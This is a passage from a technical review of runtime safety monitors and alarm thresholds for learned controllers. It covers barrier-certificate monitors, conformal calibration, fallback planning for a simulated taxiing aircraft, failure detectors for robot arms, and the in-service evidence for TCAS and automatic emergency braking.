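Cao and colleagues use a similar test for barrier certificates learned from data. The monitor multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(B(x') − B(x)), where x is the current state and x' the next. Since B is never negative, it cannot fall by more than B(x), so a stake λ of at most 1/B(x) keeps the wealth nonnegative however the machine moves.

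If λ is always 1/B(x), the wealth equals the current value of B divided by its starting value. With α = 5%, this direct monitor raises an alarm when B has grown twentyfold. If B starts at 0.1, it must reach 2 to trigger the alarm, but B can be as low as 1 in an unsafe state, so the machine could become unsafe before the alarm. The adaptive monitor of Cao and colleagues instead stakes more when B has recently been rising and nothing when it has been falling.

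They also let the alarm threshold change over a run of K steps. At step t, the threshold is

a^(K − t) / α

For a = 1 the threshold is constant. For a > 1 it starts high and falls to 1/α, which avoids alarms caused by brief early fluctuations. For a < 1 it starts low and rises to 1/α, which speeds up detection but weakens the guarantee. The paper shows that this weakening is unavoidable, because a threshold that is below 1/α at even one step cannot keep the false-alarm probability at α for every possible wealth process.

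The researchers tested the thresholds on a system with one variable and a certificate they had proved valid. They simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. The table shows the highest false-alarm rate per run from any starting state.

| Threshold | Guaranteed limit | Direct monitor | Adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from about 7 to 20 | 13.6% | 11.4% | 3.5% |
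| Constant at 20 | 5% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Falls from about 1,090 to 20 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

These limits apply to a single run, because the monitor resets its wealth to 1 at the start of each. A robot that completes 100 runs a day could average up to five false alarms a day at α = 5%. To limit the probability of any false alarm over all runs, engineers can halve the permitted error with each run, but by the tenth run the alarm threshold would be 20,480.

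### Broken certificates without danger

Two further experiments used invalid certificates. In the first, a disturbance from step 100 invalidated the certificate of a simulated oscillator. In the second, a neural network controlled a different oscillator, and the learned certificate was invalid from the start. With the constant threshold, the adaptive monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of starting states in the first experiment and 79% in the second. For the direct monitor, the figures were 18% and 24%.

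With the falling threshold, the adaptive monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs of the disturbed oscillator. The alarms were correct about the certificate, but their precision in predicting unsafe runs was zero because none of the million runs became unsafe.

In the second system, 42.9% of runs became unsafe without intervention. Stopping the system at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%, so it prevented fewer than half of the unsafe runs.

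### A robot arm with a protective stop

Cao and colleagues also monitored a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements (a vision-language-action model). The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. The arm counted as unsafe if it left a box-shaped workspace. They introduced six faults that rotated its commands or pushed its hand, and simulated 180 faulty runs.

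Each task had its own barrier, trained on 20 runs without faults. When the monitor raised an alarm, a protective stop locked the arm. A rising threshold with α = 10% was chosen to detect faults early, and it guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most about 27% per run. None of the 30 test runs without faults triggered an alarm, but with so few runs, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval still allows a false-alarm rate of up to 11.6%.

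The arm left the workspace in 83 of the 180 faulty runs without the stop and in 19 with it. Two thresholds that delay the alarm guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for a valid certificate, but in this experiment they left more runs unsafe than the setting that produced the 19, which has a weaker guarantee.

The monitor raised an alarm in 137 faulty runs, so at least 54 alarms came in runs where the arm would have stayed inside the workspace. Stopping the arm reduced the number of completed tasks only from 12 to 10, because the faults already prevented most tasks from succeeding. The researchers then used a few recorded runs with each fault to correct the arm's commands. With this correction, the arm completed 101 tasks and left the workspace once.

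The monitor received 134 exact measurements from the simulator, including the positions of all objects, which a robot with only cameras would have to estimate. Checking the barrier and updating the wealth took 0.43 milliseconds per step, so slow computation was not why the stop failed to save some runs. Under some faults, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

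## Trials on aircraft, vehicles and robots

A trial on a realistic machine can show whether the assumptions behind a proof or a calibrated bound are roughly right, whether an alarm leaves enough time to act, and whether the fallback helps.

### A taxiing aircraft with a way out

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) tested a monitor and its fallback together in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. An aircraft had to taxi along a runway within 6 metres of the centre line, while a neural network estimated its position and heading from camera images. They trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but in the tests the view could deteriorate during a run, for example when it started to rain.

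The monitor has to detect perception faults, meaning errors of more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. It cannot measure these errors directly, so it uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses each image and reconstructs it. The reconstruction is usually less accurate when the image is unfamiliar, and the monitor uses the reconstruction error as the danger score.

The threshold comes from the rank rule of Luo and colleagues, which covers one new situation. A monitor applies the rule at every step of a run, and successive images are too similar to count as exchangeable examples. An alarm several steps into a fault may also come too late. Sinha and colleagues therefore take only one example from each calibration run, the first step with a fault. The runs are independent, so these examples are exchangeable. If M calibration runs contain a fault, then

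P(no alarm up to and including the first faulty step | a fault occurs) ≤ δ + 1/(M + 1)

For a total bound of 5%, the rule needs more than 19 recorded faults to avoid constant alarms. If conditions change after calibration, the bound grows by the total variation distance between the old and new examples.

An alarm helps only if a safe action is still available. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. Here it makes two plans at every step, one for the normal task and one for the fallback:

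- Both plans begin with the same command.
- The fallback plan does not use the camera.
- For every disturbance and perception error within the assumed limits, the fallback plan ends in a recovery set, where the machine can stay safe without the camera. For the aircraft, this means standing still.

If the alarm sounds after the first command, the aircraft follows the rest of the fallback plan. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road. A simpler controller looked for a landing site only after the drone had lost its vision, and the drone came down on the road. The new controller slowed the drone and let it cross only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. The drone had a perfect monitor, so this example tested only the controller.

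The aircraft trial used 100 calibration runs and 900 test runs. The miss rate stayed within its bound at every setting. The false-alarm rate, measured as the share of alarms in runs without a perception fault, was close to zero even with a permitted miss rate of 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. When the researchers simulated the same runs without the fallback, the aircraft failed in more than 80% of those the fallback had stopped. The other stops were unnecessary for safety, even where the camera estimate was wrong.

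A run can become unsafe only if a fault occurs and the monitor misses it. If faults occurred in half of all runs, a 10% limit on missed faults would keep unsafe runs to at most 5% of the total. This assumes that the speed sensor is exact and that the weather is as varied in operation as in calibration. The simulator met both conditions by design.

### Warnings for test pilots

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* uses a person as the fallback. Test pilots fly abrupt manoeuvres to find out how an aircraft responds, so they cannot know its exact behaviour beforehand. The simulated pilot applies the rudder in one direction for one second, then in the other direction for one second. The run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, half the acceleration due to gravity. Each run uses new aircraft parameters drawn at random from a known range.

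The monitor itself is the learned part:

1. It takes the last three readings of six quantities, recorded 0.05 seconds apart, and predicts their values 0.25 seconds ahead. The researchers fitted this linear predictor to safe runs.
2. It computes the squared distance from the prediction to the nearest unsafe example, and subtracts the squared distance to the nearest safe one. A low score means danger.
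3. It sounds the alarm if the score is at or below a conformal threshold.

Each unsafe run contributes one example, recorded 0.25 seconds before the violation. The same 50 unsafe runs are both the neighbours and the calibration set, with each run scored against the other 49. This reuse does not weaken the bound, because adding the new situation to the set could only bring the recorded examples closer to an unsafe neighbour and so lower their scores. The threshold without it is therefore at least as high as the exact rank rule requires, and the monitor sounds the alarm at least as often as under that rule.

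The researchers built the monitor from ten separate datasets and tested it on 500 simulated runs. They counted a violation as missed if no alarm came at least 0.25 seconds before it. The average miss rate stayed below the permitted rate at every setting. With 50 examples, the lowest permitted rate that does not force constant alarms is 1/51, about 2%.

The study also tested a hand-made score, the predicted sideways acceleration. This score caused fewer false alarms than the nearest-neighbour score, which is unsurprising because it uses the exact definition of an unsafe run. The nearest-neighbour score did better than all the other alternatives, including the current sideways acceleration. It is useful when nobody can write a simple formula for danger, but the study did not test it in such a case.

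The hand-made score's average miss rate slightly exceeded the bound, which the researchers attribute to the small number of datasets. Chance can explain the excess. For a permitted rate of 5% and a continuous score, a threshold set from 50 examples has an average miss rate of 3.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. The average miss rate of ten such thresholds still has a standard deviation of almost one percentage point.

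A more practical concern is that the pilot would have only a quarter of a second to react to the warning, whereas the braking car's warning index allows a driver two seconds. The simulation stopped each unsafe run at the violation and did not model a pilot's response, so it cannot show how many violations the warning would prevent.

### Robots that follow instructions

Many failure detectors from 2026 monitor vision-language-action models, such as the one that controlled the robot arm in the barrier-monitoring experiment. For these detectors, a failure usually means that the robot did not complete its task, for example because it dropped a cup, which does not necessarily endanger anyone.

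The detector in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reads the model's internal activity and produces a failure score at each step. The researchers compute its time-varying alarm threshold as follows:

1. On 30% of the successful calibration runs, compute the average score at each time step and a measure of its spread.
2. For each of the other runs, find the largest excess over the average at any step, in units of the spread.
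3. Choose a multiple h that a share 1 − α of these largest excesses do not exceed. The threshold at time t is the average plus h times the spread.

As with the simpler threshold based on each run's highest score, α limits the false-alarm rate per run but not the miss rate.

The tests averaged results over permitted false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25% per run. The real robot had only 12 calibration runs for each group of familiar tasks, so at most eight runs determined h. As in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, the published formula takes an ordinary quantile of these runs' excesses. At a permitted false-alarm rate of α = 15%, this would be the seventh smallest of eight values, which a new successful run would exceed with probability 2/9, or 22%.

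The main results use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that the detector catches and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Balanced accuracy determines the sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, but not each rate separately. For an alarm that sounds at random, the sum is 100 percentage points. The table shows results for tasks that were not in the detector's training data.

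| Test | Test runs | Balanced accuracy | Misses plus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA model | 150 | 83.4% | 33.2 points |
| Simulation, LIBERO tasks, π0 model | 150 | 89.2% | 21.6 points |
| Simulation, VLABench tasks, π0.5 model | 150 | 71.3% | 57.4 points |
| Real robot arm, moving cubes, π0.5 model | 40 | 91.4% | 17.2 points |
| Real robot arm, kitchen objects, π0.5 model | 40 | 97.2% | 5.6 points |

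In the kitchen test, the false-alarm rate was at most 5.6%, well below the permitted rates. But the result is uncertain because the test had only 40 runs. About 36% of all recorded kitchen runs were failures, so at that rate the test would contain about 15. Even if the detector had caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

The researchers had a language model mark the start of each failure on video of the LIBERO simulations, then compared these marks with the alarm times. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of the marks they checked. For the failures that the detector caught, the alarm came before the marked start by an average of 2% to 8% of the run's length. This average excludes missed failures, and some individual alarms may have come much too early or too late.

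*FailureSpot* (2026) describes a detector with the same kind of band, also calibrated on successful runs of familiar tasks. Such a band can become unreliable when the surroundings change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) therefore train and calibrate on additional runs with deliberate changes, such as extra objects on the table or reworded instructions. They do not assume these runs are exchangeable with ordinary ones, so the false-alarm bound no longer strictly applies.

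They tested the detectors in simulation and on a real Franka robot arm, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. With the π0 model on the real arm, the changed data raised the average F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. An alarm that always sounds, and so gives no information, would have scored higher, at 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With the π0-FAST model, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for a constant alarm.

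### What the robot does after an alarm

A detector's score can also help prevent failures. In one simulated test from *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, the π0 model generated several possible movements at each decision, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest failure score. The success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

The choice of fallback can matter as much as the alarm. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares four fallbacks while keeping the definition of danger and its safety margin fixed. The hazard rate was 26.9% without a filter, and retreating lowered it by about 20 percentage points. Holding still, as the protective stop in the barrier-monitoring experiment does, reduced task performance the most without measurably improving safety.

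The other two fallbacks changed the robot's command as little as possible, which can leave the robot close to the edge of the permitted region with little room for error. Adjusting the command to satisfy a barrier condition gave a hazard rate 9 to 14 points higher than retreat did. Searching among sampled commands gave a rate 15 to 33 points higher, which cancels most or all of the benefit.

### Aircraft collision alerts in service

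*A unified methodology for the evaluation of hazard alerting systems* (Kuchar, 1995) provided the basis for judging alerting systems by operating curves. Such a curve shows, for every possible threshold, the probability that an alert succeeds and the probability that it is unnecessary. Unlike in an ordinary ROC curve, an alert that comes too late counts as a failure. Winder and Kuchar later tracked both probabilities through an encounter.

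The best-documented example in service is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners worldwide must carry. It uses hand-written rules and has no learned component. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory that tells the pilots how to change or limit their vertical speed.

Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, analysed 36,689 resolution advisories that radars recorded around five US metropolitan areas in 2008 and 2009. About 66% came from encounters with a vertical separation of about 500 feet, and another 7% from encounters at about 1,000 feet. Both are normal, safe distances under air traffic rules. An advisory is unnecessary under the international definition if the system worked to specification but there was no risk of collision. Roughly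 three quarters of the advisories may meet this definition.

The two groups have different causes. TCAS uses a vertical threshold of at least 600 feet, so two level aircraft 500 feet apart trigger an advisory if they also pass close enough horizontally. At 1,000 feet, the usual cause is an aircraft climbing or descending towards its assigned altitude. TCAS has no information about the pilots' plan to level off, so it projects the current path onwards.

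Many of these advisories cause little disruption. In about 80% of the encounters at these two distances, the TCAS advisory was only to keep or reduce vertical speed. This graded response makes low precision more tolerable than it would be if every alarm triggered an emergency manoeuvre. The designers chose a threshold that triggers warnings for level aircraft 500 feet apart because a sudden manoeuvre by either one would leave little time for a second warning.

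The 73% is a share of advisories, not of safe encounters, so it is not a false-alarm rate. The records also can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because the radars recorded data only while an advisory was active, which leaves out any dangerous encounter that had no advisory.

Analysts estimate collision risk by simulating large numbers of encounters. MIT Lincoln Laboratory did this in a safety study of TCAS version 7.1, using a statistical model of how aircraft meet in US airspace. The result depends on that model, just as proofs that assume a known model depend on the model they assume. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes the intended successor to TCAS, ACAS X, which its designers tune for both safety and acceptability to users.

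### Automatic emergency braking

US regulators use a different kind of evidence for cars. A May 2024 final rule from the road safety agency NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), requires automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning on all new light vehicles. It includes test scenarios in which the car must avoid contact with a vehicle or pedestrian, and it limits braking when there is no danger.

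The agency's earlier proposal, also titled *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, names two scenarios for unnecessary braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover road trenches. In the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles.

Passing such tests rules out some known errors but does not establish an error rate. If a car drove over the plate ten times without braking, its true rate of unnecessary braking there could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The test also would not cover bridges, shadows or other causes of false detections.

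The safety cases for TCAS and automatic emergency braking are based on simulations, prescribed tests and experience in service. Neither system has formal bounds on its miss rate or false-alarm rate like those conformal calibration provides.

### How people respond

The benefit of an alert depends on how people respond to it. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace and found that pilots often did not follow resolution advisories correctly. Every day, some aircraft also flew with TCAS out of service or in a mode that issues no resolution advisories. The study assessed responses 8 and 12 seconds after an advisory, much longer than the quarter of a second in the flight-testing simulation.

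*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports an experiment in which pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Training helped, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Automatic execution of the advisories increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

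Suppose a monitor misses 5% of violations, and its alerts prevent a violation only when the pilot complies fully, which happens 68% of the time. The monitor and pilot together then prevent 0.95 × 0.68, or about 65%, of violations. This estimate is pessimistic because partial compliance is often enough, but it shows that many violations can still occur even when the monitor misses few of them.

Pilots' responses also vary with the situation. Londner and Moss point out in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* that simulations usually draw the response independently of the encounter's geometry and the type of alert, so they can underestimate the collision risk. If pilots respond worst in the most dangerous encounters, the risk is higher than an estimate based on their average response.

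Frequent false alarms can make people respond less. In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares describes detectors for cargo and explosives that perform well in tests but lose their operators' trust in use, so operators may ignore them or switch them off. Part of the reason is that real threats are rare, so most alarms can be false even when the miss and false-alarm rates that developers look at are low. Operators notice how few alarms are real. The TCAS records do not show whether unnecessary advisories caused the poor compliance in Europe. The two studies covered different airspace, and neither compared pilots who had received many such advisories with pilots who had received few.

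### How large a trial must be

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 5% of violations, a trial must include 59 violations, as many as calibration needs, and the monitor must catch them all. This takes about 590 runs if one run in ten contains a violation, and about 5.9 million if one in 100,000 does. On a real machine, the fallback must also stay inactive during these runs.

False alarms are far easier to measure because almost every ordinary run is safe. Observing 59 such runs without an alarm is enough to support a 5% limit on the probability of a false alarm per run.

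Engineers could test the safety of the whole system instead of measuring the miss rate. If accidents are independent and equally likely in every hour, and none occurs in n hours of operation, the accident rate is below about 3/n per hour with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million hours would take about 30 million hours without an accident.

Researchers can deliberately produce rare violations in a simulator. In the flight-testing study, they drew new aircraft parameters until they had 50 unsafe runs. The resulting miss rate applies to the real aircraft only if the simulated violations resemble real ones, which is hard to confirm with only a few real violations.

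Changing the system adds to the trial hours needed, because hours logged before the change are weak evidence about the new version. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated an earlier revision of TCAS, it found that a fix for one type of encounter often made the system perform worse in others. Retraining a neural network carries a similar risk, because the network may start making errors in situations it used to handle well.
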